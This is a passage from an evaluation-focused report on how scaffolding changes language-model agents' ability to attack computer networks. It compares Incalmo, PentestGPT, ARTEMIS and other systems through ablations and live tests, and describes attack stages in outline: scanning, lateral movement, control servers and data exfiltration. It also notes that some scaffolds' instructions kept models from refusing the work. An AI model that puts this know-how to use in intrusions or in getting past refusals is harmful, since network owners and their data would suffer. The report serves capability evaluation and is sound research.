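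The January results use the best of five trials, on the grounds that a real attacker can run the model again. That is reasonable on an unmonitored network, but it makes the agents look more reliable than they are. An agent with a 20% chance of success in each independent trial has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The same rule applied to models with and without Incalmo, so it does not explain the difference between them.

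### Why agents with a command line failed

The researchers wrote a reference solution for each network, listing the tasks needed to reach every goal and the commands to carry them out. They then compared these solutions with the logs of agents without Incalmo. They looked most closely at how ExpertPromptShell, a command-line agent and the strongest of these agents, performed on the Equifax network and the chain.

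Between 47% and 90% of the agent's commands were irrelevant to any successful attack, depending on the model and the network. It tried to guess passwords, searched for misconfigured files and attacked services that had no exploitable flaw. Other systems ran even less relevant commands. PentestGPT, an earlier language-model system for penetration testing, often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own machine. Caldera, an attack program that does not use a language model, frequently attacked that machine.

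The measure of relevance is strict because the writer of a reference solution already knows where everything is. An intruder has to look in places that turn out to be empty, so some of the irrelevant commands were a normal part of searching. The researchers did check by hand that the irrelevant commands were not part of a different route to the goal.

When the agent chose a relevant task, it used wrong commands between 6% and 41% of the time. Even at the lower rate, errors add up over a long attack. If a wrongly written exploit fails on the first web server, the agent never sees the machines behind that server and may conclude that the server was safe.

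Even when ExpertPromptShell with Claude Sonnet 4 broke in, it often ran the exploit again for each new command. An intruder normally uses an exploit once, to install a program that takes further orders from a central control server. Exploits do not always work, so a command is less likely to arrive if it has to pass through several machines controlled by repeated exploits. The agent also used ordinary remote logins, which worked on the chain network, but firewalls blocked them on other networks.

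The last problem was memory. All the earlier systems added the output of their commands to the text the model reads. In one run, 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens, about a fifth of them from a single command that listed file paths. The researchers think such long records made it hard for the models to keep to a plan. Long records can't explain every failure, though, since PentestGPT gave up after six commands at most.

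Anthropic describes one such run on the Equifax network by Claude Sonnet 3.5, which had a command line and the usual security tools. The model explored the attacker's own machine, then ended the run on the grounds that the environment was too restricted. It never scanned the target network. More reliable exploit code would not have helped, because the model had not found anything to exploit.

### What Incalmo takes over

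Incalmo gives the model a much smaller set of choices. The model starts with a description of the tasks it can order, the goal of the attack and a few facts, such as the range of addresses to target. It then writes short programs to order tasks or request information. There are five tasks, and in the standard version conventional software carries them out without a language model.

| Task the model can order | What the software does |
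|---|---|
| Scan a network | Runs scanning programs and records the machines, services and known flaws they find |
| Move to another machine | Looks up a suitable exploit in a library, runs it, and installs a remote-control program |
| Gain wider rights | Looks up and runs an exploit that raises the intruder's privileges on a machine |
| Find information | Searches the usual folders for valuable data and login details |
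| Exfiltrate data | Finds the shortest route back to the attacker and copies the data along it |

Three services support these tasks. The first keeps a structured record of the network and updates it after each task, so the model can look up which machines run a certain network service without rereading old scan results. The second uses that record to work out possible attack paths and can recommend what to do next. The third is a control server that sends commands to captured machines without repeating the original exploit. The services address, in order, the overloaded memory, irrelevant tasks and unreliable control seen in the logs.

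A run on the Equifax network shows how the model and the software divided the work. Sonnet 4 first ordered a scan, which found the two vulnerable web servers. It chose to infect one of them, and the software ran the exploit and installed the control program. That server was a dead end, so the model tried the other. It then ordered a search for information, and the software found the stored login details. The model decided to use them to get into the databases and take the data out. The software worked out that it could copy the files to a web server and download them from there. This continued until Incalmo had taken data from all 48 databases.

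The reference solution for this network contains 246 tasks, about five for each database. If an agent had to complete every task itself and succeeded at each 99% of the time, it would finish without an error in only 8% of runs. The model using Incalmo made roughly six kinds of decision, such as whether to scan, which server to attack first, and where to go after the dead end. At 99% reliability, it would get all six right 94% of the time. It can also write a loop that applies one decision to every database. The planning layer reduces the number of steps the model has to get right and leaves the repetitive ones to code that people can test in advance. This calculation ignores retries, which would help the agent without Incalmo more.

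### The results with and without it

In the November result, Incalmo acquired critical assets, meaning important machines or data, on 37 networks, but it did not necessarily take over all 37 completely. The January version reports complete and partial success separately. With Incalmo, at least one model reached every goal on five of the 10 networks and some of the goals on another four. Anthropic notes that without Incalmo, the only success by any model was a single file that Sonnet 3.5 took from the chain.

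The gap in intermediate progress was similar. Depending on the network, the best runs reached 48% to 100% of the states in a complete attack with Incalmo, and 1% to 30% without it.

Small models with Incalmo outperformed large models without it on 9 of the 10 networks. In January the researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The small models with Incalmo achieved full success on five networks, while the large models without it did not achieve it on any. On the chain, for example, Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo stole all 25 files and Sonnet 3.5 without it stole one. The way the task was presented mattered far more than model size in these tests, although larger models usually perform better.

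Few models could repeat a complete success. Haiku 3.5 achieved one in all five trials on the Colonial Pipeline network, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in four of five on the Equifax network. Every other pairing of model and network succeeded far less often. Partial success was more consistent, with both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 achieving it in every trial on half the networks.

In the November version, successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost less than $15 in language model fees. On average, Sonnet 4 read about 269,000 tokens and wrote about 7,200 per attack. Its longest run used about 1.5 million tokens, less than the 2.5 million that AISI allows for one short hacking task. Incalmo therefore changed the result without a large computing budget. The fees don't cover the work of designing the toolkit and writing its roughly 8,000 lines of code, but anyone who obtains the toolkit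 can use it without repeating that work.

### Taking the toolkit apart

The researchers ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, to find which part of the toolkit produced the large overall gain. The first two in the table come from the January version and the third from the November version.

| Change to Incalmo | What the model still had | Result |
|---|---|---|
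| Replace the high-level tasks with 19 low-level actions | The services and ready-made exploits | No goal reached on any of 10 networks |
| Close the network record and path service to the model | The five tasks and the software behind them | Each model succeeded on 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| Have language models carry out all the tasks | The five tasks and the services | No success on any of three networks |

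The first ablation is the most informative because it left the models with the exploits. The 19 actions included reading a file and running a ready-made attack on the flaw in the Equifax servers, and they corresponded to the building blocks that Incalmo's software uses for its high-level tasks. The models also kept access to the record of the network and the possible attack paths. All six still failed to reach a single goal, so besides the exploits they needed software to assemble the small actions into a complete step, such as capturing a machine and keeping control of it.

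This version also stopped the models from writing their own commands, which may have caused part of the failure. Sonnet 3.5 did better on the chain with an ordinary command line than with the 19 actions. The ablation therefore probably exaggerates how much the high-level tasks add compared with giving a model both the exploit library and an unrestricted command line.

The second ablation understates the value of the services. It stopped the model from consulting them, but the software that carried out the tasks still used them to choose exploits and find routes through the network. The drop of one to five networks therefore reflects only the benefit of letting the model see this information. Removing the services entirely would presumably reduce performance further, and could stop some of the tasks from working.

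In the third ablation, the researchers wrote language-model agents for each of the five tasks. The planner could still order a scan or a move to another machine, but a language model had to work out the commands. With language models in all the execution roles, Incalmo failed on all three networks tested. The attack still failed when the work was divided between a planner and helpers, because the helpers were no better at writing commands than the original agent. Three networks are a small sample, and the result applies to the models and helper designs of 2025, but it is evidence against the idea that a good list of tasks was enough by itself.

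On these networks, the models needed both high-level tasks and dependable software to carry them out. The third ablation shows that the lack of a clear way to express plans does not fully explain the first ablation's result, because the language-model helpers did not manage any part of an attack. Working exploits alone were not enough either, since the models still fell short with the 19 actions.

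### How much belongs to the model

In July 2025 Carnegie Mellon announced the work in a press release, carried by Business Wire, as a demonstration that language models can autonomously plan and execute sophisticated attacks. The release mentions the supporting software, but it also describes a language model as exploiting weaknesses, installing malicious programs and stealing the data. In the standard version of Incalmo, the model ordered each of these tasks and conventional software carried them out. Nobody guided the system during an attack, so "autonomously" is accurate for the system as a whole, but it overstates what the language model did.

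In Anthropic's account of Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax network, the toolkit supplied the knowledge of the flaw, the exploit, the movement between machines and the removal of the data, while the model supplied the strategy. Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 already had enough strategic reasoning but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems without help.

That inference has some support. The model was unchanged, so anything it did well with Incalmo must have been within its abilities. Without access to the services, the models could not ask for a recommended next step, but they still succeeded on some networks. Results with Incalmo also varied by model. Four of the six models in the January version took all the Equifax data, and the other two took only some.

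But the model did not devise the strategy entirely on its own. Incalmo gave it five options (scanning, moving through the network, gaining rights, finding information and taking data out), which outlined an intrusion before the model made any decision. Sonnet 3.5 never scanned the target network without Incalmo, but chose to scan when Incalmo listed it as an option. The planning layer could therefore make a model that had looked incompetent look strategically skilled, even though its ability to choose was the same.

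The remaining failures also show where the models' planning was weak. On four of the ten January networks, no model achieved more than partial success, often because models reached one goal and stopped. They could have learned from the path service that there was more to find, but they did not query it. On the one network where every model failed, the attacker had to scan once from outside and again from inside. The best models never ran the second scan because they turned to other machines instead. The researchers attribute some of this failure to the path service, which had no detailed record of which machines could reach which services.

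All three ablations remove something from the toolkit. Estimating the model's share of the result requires replacing the model with a simple program that follows the path service's recommendations. One way to divide a joint result is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The model succeeded on 3 networks without the toolkit and on 37 with it. If the simple program would succeed on x networks with the toolkit, the model's share is half of 3 + (37 − x), or 20 − x/2.

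If the simple program would fail on every network, the model gets credit for 20 of the 37 networks and the toolkit for 17. If it would succeed on 30, the model's share falls to 5 and the toolkit's rises to 32. Both values of x, 0 and 30, are invented, but they show why the jump from 3 to 37 cannot settle how to divide the credit. The jump measures what the toolkit adds to the model, but not how replaceable the model is.

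Conventional software can do some of the planning in other systems. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reversed Incalmo's arrangement by having a planning program choose the steps and language models carry them out. This raised success rates by over 20% compared with Claude Code. They tested it on isolated vulnerable systems, so the results do not show that the same program could plan an attack on the Equifax network.

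How much the toolkit contributes also changes as models improve. Anthropic reports that a later model, Sonnet 4.5, completed the Equifax attack in two of five trials using only a command line. The toolkit therefore added less for Sonnet 4.5 on that network than it had for Sonnet 3.5, which depended on it almost entirely.

For a hazard definition, the exact share each part contributes may matter less than who can combine the parts. Incalmo raised the performance of models from three companies, including small, cheap ones that were nearly harmless on these networks by themselves. A rule based on how models perform with the best available toolkit would have covered those small models, while one based on how they perform with a standard command line would have missed even the large ones.

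### Known flaws, absent defenders and tailored tools

The researchers limited Incalmo to known vulnerabilities. A network with every security update installed and no configuration mistakes would have resisted the attacks in the study, though an attacker who can discover new flaws might still get in. Many real networks still have known vulnerabilities, however. Anthropic points out that the Equifax breach happened months after the flaw became public. Software that can exploit such a flaw across a whole network within an hour would leave companies less time to repair it.

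The networks also had no defenders to block a scan, remove a control program or disable a stolen login, so an agent could fail repeatedly without alerting anyone. In its attack on Equifax, Incalmo infected the databases and moved their contents through a web server, which would have given a monitoring team many chances to notice. SC Magazine UK quotes the lead researcher, Brian Singer, as unsure how well defences that depend on human operators will cope at machine speed. That is a reasonable concern about an attack lasting 12 minutes, but the study could not test it. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) credits MHBench with moving beyond single machines, and goes further by testing on a live company-style network with security software on its machines.

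A more serious doubt is that the toolkit may suit the test networks better than it would suit real ones. Anthropic says some tooling in the January version was "built specifically with these research scenarios in mind", and that real networks would require new tools. The same team chose the flaws in the test networks and wrote the library of exploits. If the library covers every flaw on the path, a success is little evidence of what would happen if an exploit were missing.

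The November version partly addresses this objection. Its 30 generated networks have layouts that nobody designed around Incalmo, and the toolkit can draw on Metasploit, a large public collection of exploits. The software works from a record of each network rather than a fixed map. But the flaws and mistakes in the generated networks still came from a set the researchers had prepared, so these networks are better evidence that Incalmo can handle unfamiliar layouts than unfamiliar weaknesses.

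There have been few independent checks. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of attack planning for defence exercises, found no multi-host benchmark other than MHBench, but could not use it because it was not yet public at the time of testing.

One outside group ran Incalmo on a real network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals and several AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Incalmo used GPT-5, a newer model than any in its own January tests, but it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its "rigid task graph", meaning that the toolkit could not adapt its sequence of tasks to what it encountered.

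The comparison disadvantaged Incalmo in some respects. The task was to find and report as many weaknesses as possible, whereas Incalmo's designers built it to capture particular machines and data. It accepted only a list of targets, so it did not receive the written instructions that most other agents got. Its designers had found its path search adequate for networks of hundreds of machines, not thousands. Lin and colleagues were also introducing their own scaffold, and there were too few runs for firm statistical conclusions.

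Even so, GPT-5 found real weaknesses on the same university network with less specialised scaffolds. It submitted seven findings in Codex and five in the Cybench agent, and four were valid in each case. Incalmo had raised the number of successes from 3 to 37 on its designers' networks, but here GPT-5, a newer model, produced fewer findings with it than with a general-purpose programming agent. A regulator who had adopted Incalmo as the official "best scaffold" would have recorded GPT-5 as incapable on this network.

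## What tools, teams of agents and memory add

Incalmo combined high-level tasks, ready-made exploits and a record of the network, so its results do not show what each ordinary part of a scaffold contributes. Other researchers have compared a model's performance with and without tools, a task list, a longer memory or helper agents, mostly on single exercises rather than networks. The experiments from before 2025 also used models that are now several generations old. They still show which weakness each part addresses, but the size of the gains may no longer apply.

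### Tools for running and inspecting programs

A model that cannot run a program has to guess how the program will behave. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that put models in this position. In some of them, the model received the source code of a small program and had to supply an input that would exploit a flaw in it, without writing out any reasoning. Scores were low, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

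Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, repeated two groups of these tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, Python for constructing precise inputs, and a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows its internal state. Naptime also checked automatically whether an input had worked. The table gives scores out of 1. Where the model had 20 attempts, its best result counts.

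| Test and model | Prompt only, 1 attempt | Prompt only, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

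Google's headline figure was a twentyfold improvement on the buffer overflow tests, from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00, but that compares one attempt without tools to at least ten with them. When GPT-4 Turbo had one attempt in each condition, its score still rose from 0.02 without tools to 0.71 with them, so most of the gain on these tests came from the scaffold. The figures for the memory corruption tests come from a corrected version, with better crash detection and without an unintended easy solution. On a single attempt at these tests, Naptime helped GPT-4 Turbo only slightly and made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. The benefit appeared over repeated attempts, because the models with tools kept finding new solutions while the models without them soon stopped improving.

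GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on the buffer overflow tests. To use Naptime, a model has to request the right code, write a working script, run the target and report the result, and smaller models could not reliably do all of that in one run. Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability.

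EnIGMA, another agent from 2024, gave the model tools for using programs that stay open and wait for more input, such as debuggers and connections to remote servers. It also used a second model to summarise long outputs. EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at high-school level.

It is less clear how much of EnIGMA's performance came from those tools. In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared its published scores with those of a plainer agent they ran on newer releases of the same models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA had solved 13.5% of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, and the plainer agent solved 13%. EnIGMA solved more tasks on Cybench (20% against 15%) but fewer on a third set (26% against 38%). Updating the model had helped about as much as adding the special tools, or more.

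### Keeping track of the attack

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on models' tendency to lose track of where they are in an attack. The study first tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard could break into 13 practice machines. The models had no tools of their own, so professional testers carried out the models' suggestions and reported the results without adding advice. The models were good at many single steps, such as interpreting a scan or reading source code. They failed most often because they lost earlier findings as the conversation outgrew the amount of text they could read at once. They also tended to pursue the latest lead exhaustively and neglect older ones.

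PentestGPT divides the work among three separate conversations with the model. The first maintains a task tree, a nested list of what the tester has tried, what each attempt revealed and what remains to be done. It also chooses the next task from the tree. The second starts afresh for each task and turns it into commands. The third condenses long outputs. After every update to the tree, PentestGPT checks that only entries at the ends of its branches have changed, which stops the model from accidentally rewriting the rest of the plan.

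One practice machine shows why this helps. It had a service for uploading files and a website that displayed them, and a successful attack needed both. Without PentestGPT, the model found that it could upload files but never connected this with the website. With PentestGPT's task tree, it examined both services before going deeper into either, noticed that they shared files, and got in.

GPT-4 broke into five of the 13 machines by itself and eight with PentestGPT. When Deng and colleagues removed the conversation that kept the task tree, the system completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 alone. Removing the conversation that condensed outputs made little difference. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the tree, at least with a model limited to reading 32,000 tokens at a time. Each target was a single machine, and people still had to carry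 out the system's instructions.

Some of the same researchers returned to the problem with newer models in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that agents fail at long attacks because they cannot judge how difficult a line of attack will be. Their new version of PentestGPT estimates the difficulty of each branch of the tree from how many steps probably remain, how strong the evidence is, how much of the model's reading limit is already used, and how often similar attempts have worked. It abandons a branch that looks hopeless and starts on another.

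The new system captured four of the five target machines on GOAD, a practice network of Windows servers that an intruder has to attack through a chain of 5 to 10 steps. None of the five earlier systems in the study captured more than two. The new system's difficulty estimates don't account for all of the improvement, because it also had 38 security tools and a separate memory store. Removing components showed that the tools mattered most on short tasks, while the estimates and the memory produced the gains on longer ones.

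### Memory that outlasts a single task

In the 2026 study by Deng and colleagues, two researchers read the records of 200 failed attempts and found that forgetting caused 18% of the failures. An agent would discover a password early on, lose it from its context window (the text the model can read at once), and then have to find it again or fail to log in. A larger window postpones this problem but leaves more old output for the model to search through.

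*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a 630-line scaffold that separates lasting memory from temporary memory. A planner keeps the task tree, and a shared store holds findings and captured accounts. For each task, the planner starts an executor with an empty memory. The executor works out the commands, corrects its own errors, returns a summary and is then discarded. This limits how much text the model has to read and keeps confused reasoning in one task from spreading to the next. Discarding the executor does not undo its changes to the network, so an account it locked stays locked.

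Happe and Cito tested Cochise with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on GOAD, whose machines belong to three domains (groups of machines that share accounts and administrators). Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three of its five runs. In pilot runs, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal programming scaffold that doesn't manage long-term memory, gained initial access but got no further.

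This is some of the most direct evidence that memory matters on a network, but it is limited. Happe and Cito describe the pilot result as an observation about one model with one scaffold at one time, and do not claim that minimal scaffolds in general would fail. Cochise also differs from mini-SWE-agent in ways other than memory, which may also have affected the result.

Research on programming agents separates the effects of each part more cleanly. *Harness Engineering* (2026) discusses an experiment in which software automatically improved a simple scaffold for fixing bugs. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the success rate and new tools added 3.3, while changes to the written instructions alone lowered it by 2.3. Programming agents benefit from remembering where things are in a large body of code, which is somewhat like exploring a network, but nobody has measured these effects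 separately for a whole intrusion.

### Teams of specialised agents

A single agent that has spent an hour on one type of flaw often has trouble switching to another. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives the decision to switch to a separate agent. A planner explores a website and decides what to attack. A manager then chooses among six agents, most of which specialise in one type of web flaw or one tool. The manager receives the results of each run and can send the same agent back with better instructions or try a different one.

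In one successful run, information passed between the specialists although each one worked on its own small problem. The first specialist logged in but never opened the administrators' page. Later attempts opened that page and found one of the flaws there. When the manager called its third type of specialist, the manager had enough information to direct that agent to the page's menus, where the agent exploited a second flaw.

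The test set was 14 real web flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended. The team of GPT-4 agents exploited six of them (42%) within five attempts, about twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent. The team succeeded in 18% of individual attempts, about four times the single agent's rate. An agent given a description of the flaw in advance did better than the team did without one.

Tests that removed parts of the system suggest where the gain came from. Replacing the specialists with one general hacking agent cut the success rate per attempt by about half, and so did taking away each specialist's handful of reference documents. Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore came from the documents. Sending specialists at random, without the planner and manager, cut the rate to a thirteenth of the full system's, though with only 14 flaws tested, that figure rests on very few successes.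 The scaffold also could not make up for a weak model. The same team exploited none of the flaws when it ran on either of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Udeshi and colleagues tested their agent system, D-CIPHER, with and without its planner on 200 tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. The planner delegates jobs to executors, which start each job with a fresh conversation and report back. A third agent looks over the task first and writes the opening instructions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, the full system solved 38 tasks (19%), while a single executor without the planner solved 28 (14%). With GPT-4o the difference was only 21 tasks to 18.

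The GPT-4o difference may be mostly noise. GPT-4o also solved three fewer tasks when the setting that controls how random its output is was lowered slightly, from 1.0 to 0.95. Adding agents did not reliably increase the number of tasks solved. For Sonnet, removing the agent that wrote the opening instructions raised the score to 22%, although it lowered the score on Cybench.

The agents that carry out the plan also have to be capable. When Udeshi and colleagues kept Sonnet as the planner but used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as the executor, the system solved 13% of the tasks, slightly fewer than Sonnet solved without a planner. Similarly, Incalmo's plans failed when language models had to carry them out.

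### The same model on a live network

Unlike the team experiments described so far, the university study by Lin and colleagues involved a sizeable network. It tested their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, alongside the systems that produced modest results there. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that can create any number of helpers and writes tailored instructions for each. It keeps a task list and notes. When its working text fills up, it summarises its progress, clears the text and starts a new session. A separate component checks whether a reported weakness is real before submitting it.

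Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in three scaffolds, which were ARTEMIS, Codex and the Cybench agent. They scored each finding for technical difficulty and potential harm. They also ran two of the three scaffolds on Cybench's isolated exercises.

| Scaffold around GPT-5 | Valid findings on the live network | Score on the live network | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 45.9% |
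| Codex | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Not tested |
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 48.6% |

On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as the Cybench agent with the same model. On the isolated exercises, the difference was about one task, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They had not expected a large gain there, because ARTEMIS helps the model organise a long job but adds no security knowledge, and a short exercise needs little organising.

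The counts are small, and ARTEMIS's lead in valid findings is only two. Most of the gap in scores comes from the kind of weakness each system found. Codex and the Cybench agent mainly reported weaknesses that a scanning program can detect, while ARTEMIS exploited some that took more skill. ARTEMIS also reported more false alarms than the professionals did. For instance, when a server sent it back to the login page, it took the response as proof of a successful login.

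Running for longer may explain much of ARTEMIS's advantage over the other agents. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and the Cybench agent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours, of which Lin and colleagues counted the first ten. They did not test it without its notes, helpers or checker, so it is unclear whether the team structure mattered or whether any scaffold that kept GPT-5 working that long would have done as well. The helpers did give ARTEMIS one advantage over people, because it could send one to investigate as soon as a scan turned up something interesting, with up to eight working in parallel. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

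In the study's best-known result, ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. That was a different version, which scored 95.2 using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten. Since both versions used the same scaffold, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the models.

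Scaffolds also affected whether the models would do the work. Claude Code (running Sonnet 4) and MAPTA (a multi-agent system running GPT-5) produced no findings because the models refused the task. The same models did not refuse in either version of ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold and its instructions. A test that counts a refusal as a lack of ability would therefore understate what the model can do in a different scaffold.

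To find out what limited ARTEMIS, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint. This suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble noticing where to make them, a problem that better exploitation tools would not have solved.

Even this study did not measure an end-to-end operation. Scores depended on the separate weaknesses found rather than on progress towards a final objective. ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, whereas the best professionals used what they found to get further into the network. In one case it reported minor faults in a remote-control device and overlooked a flaw that would have given it control of Windows machines. The university's staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

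### Where extra parts added little

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) set out to show that elaborate scaffolds were unnecessary. Working at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, they returned to the InterCode-CTF exercises, of which EnIGMA had solved 72 out of 100. They removed 15 tasks that had stopped working or required vision, and their agents solved 81 of the remaining 85 within five attempts each. Even if all the removed tasks are counted as failures, the agents solved more than EnIGMA, without any of its interactive tools.

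Their agent wrote down a thought before each command and made a plan partway through the task. It ran on Kali Linux with some extra packages and had up to 30 turns. Taking away any one of these features usually cost only a few tasks:

| Change to the agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of the stronger o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
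| No extra software packages | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Older method of reading commands from the model's text | 73 |
| Smaller model (GPT-4o mini) for thoughts and actions | 71 |

The largest loss from any scaffold feature came from how the scaffold extracted commands from the model's text. Planning, which has received far more attention, made a difference of three tasks.

The experiment seems to be better evidence against complicated scaffolds than against scaffolds in general. The original InterCode set-up cut every output to 500 characters and showed the model only its five latest exchanges. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in that set-up, even with ten attempts at each. When GPT-4o did everything in the improved agent, it solved 79 in five attempts. Basic repairs to a poor scaffold nearly doubled the result, so it is important that a standard set-up gets those basics right.

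The exercises were also easy and old. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes submitted the answer to a different task, a sign that some solutions may have been in the training data. They asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks. It got nine right, but seven of those may simply have been easy, so the test did not settle whether answers had leaked. Leaked answers would raise any agent's score on these tasks and leave less room for a better scaffold to improve it.

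The cybersecurity part of UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reached a similar result in 2025. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and InterCode, with ten attempts per task, then changed one thing at a time. Changing a single tool or prompt had no significant effect on the overall success rate.

The organisers warn that larger changes might matter, and that they had few models, few variations and limited statistical power. Removing one tool may also do little because an agent with a command line can often do the same job another way. The two findings are compatible, because Naptime compared a full set of tools with none, whereas the joint exercise removed one tool and left a usable set. The joint exercise also found faults in the test machines, which the models ran into on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still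 be solved by other means, but the faults could easily hide a tool's effect if it was small.

Recent programming studies with newer models mostly support simple scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with three fuller alternatives, including Codex, on 58 series of related requests. None of the alternatives improved the success rate of any of the four models, and in five of the 12 comparisons the fuller scaffold did clearly worse. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3, for example, used half as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. One of the three models, though, lost 5.8 to 7.5 percentage points in its worst scaffold.

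The pattern does not hold for every kind of work. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace, who fixed the analysis plan in advance and tested five models in three scaffolds on general research and assistant tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 percentage points. Neither that study nor the programming studies tested agents on an opponent's network, where an agent must find out what is there before it can decide what to do.

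Companies that sell security systems have made stronger claims for the scaffold. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AISLE found small open models with well-engineered scaffolds can match leading models on some hacking tasks. But AISLE's comparison after Mythos Preview did not isolate the scaffold's effect, because the small models received hints and the relevant code. To show that the surrounding system matters more than the model, AISLE would have to run the same models on whole programs with and without its system to measure the system's contribution, then change the model while keeping the system fixed to measure the model's.

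### From single exercises to networks

A 2026 study of agents' failures by Deng and colleagues helps explain why results from exercises are a poor guide to performance on networks. They divided the failures into two groups. In one, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or misused one. In the other, it had what it needed but forgot something, committed too early, explored for too long or failed to connect the stages of the attack. Better tools resolved 68% of the failures on web exercises of one to three steps, but on the GOAD network 79% persisted whatever tools the agent had.

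The researchers designed both the categories and a product intended to fix the second one, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the direction agrees with the ARTEMIS results and with the researchers' own tests of five existing scaffolds around GPT-5. Those scaffolds each solved between 40% and 49% of 104 web exercises. On GOAD, four captured one machine out of five and the other captured two. The scaffold that did best on GOAD, an earlier version of Cochise with built-in knowledge of Windows networks, did worst on the set of 13 single machines.

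The gains from task tracking and memory seem the most likely in this section to carry over to other settings. Agents first used the task tree in 2023 to attack single machines, and both of the systems that did well on GOAD in 2026 use a version of it. However, no study has removed only the tree or only the memory from an agent attacking a large network, and GOAD has few machines and no active defenders.

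Basic tools carry over to network attacks only in that an agent needs a way to run commands. None of these studies tested whether Naptime's debugger or EnIGMA's interactive tools help with a whole intrusion. They might help an agent exploit a difficult flaw, but they don't address forgotten passwords or neglected leads. The web specialists of Zhu and colleagues and the planner in D-CIPHER are also untested on networks. ARTEMIS, a system with helpers, did well on a real network, but that result doesn't show that the helpers were the reason.

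If a scaffold doesn't improve results on exercises, that is equally weak evidence about how it will perform on networks. An evaluator who had tested ARTEMIS only on Cybench could reasonably have dropped it for the simpler agent, which did far worse on the university network. Evaluators who choose a scaffold by its capture-the-flag results may therefore discard the one most useful for end-to-end operations.

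## Whether stronger models still need special scaffolds

Many of the scaffold experiments used older models, and newer ones may not need the same help. Anthropic tested this on the simulated Equifax network by running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a command line and the usual security tools. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 had failed with those alone and succeeded only with Incalmo, the toolkit that carries out whole stages of an attack for the model. The table summarises Anthropic's account of the three attempts.

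| Stage | Sonnet 3.5, standard tools | Sonnet 3.5, Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5, standard tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the targets | Searched its own machine and gave up | Ordered a scan that took seconds | Scanned the network itself in about two minutes |
| Recognise the flaw | Never got this far | The toolkit supplied it | Identified the web application and recalled its known flaw |
| Exploit the flaw | Never got this far | The toolkit did it | Wrote a working exploit |
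| Reach and take the data | Never got this far | Took data from all 48 databases | Took data from at least two databases |

Sonnet 4.5 had the technical knowledge that Incalmo had provided for Sonnet 3.5. It identified the application from the web server's responses, recalled a serious flaw in it, and wrote the exploit without looking anything up. It then found login keys on the server and used them to read files on databases it could not reach directly.

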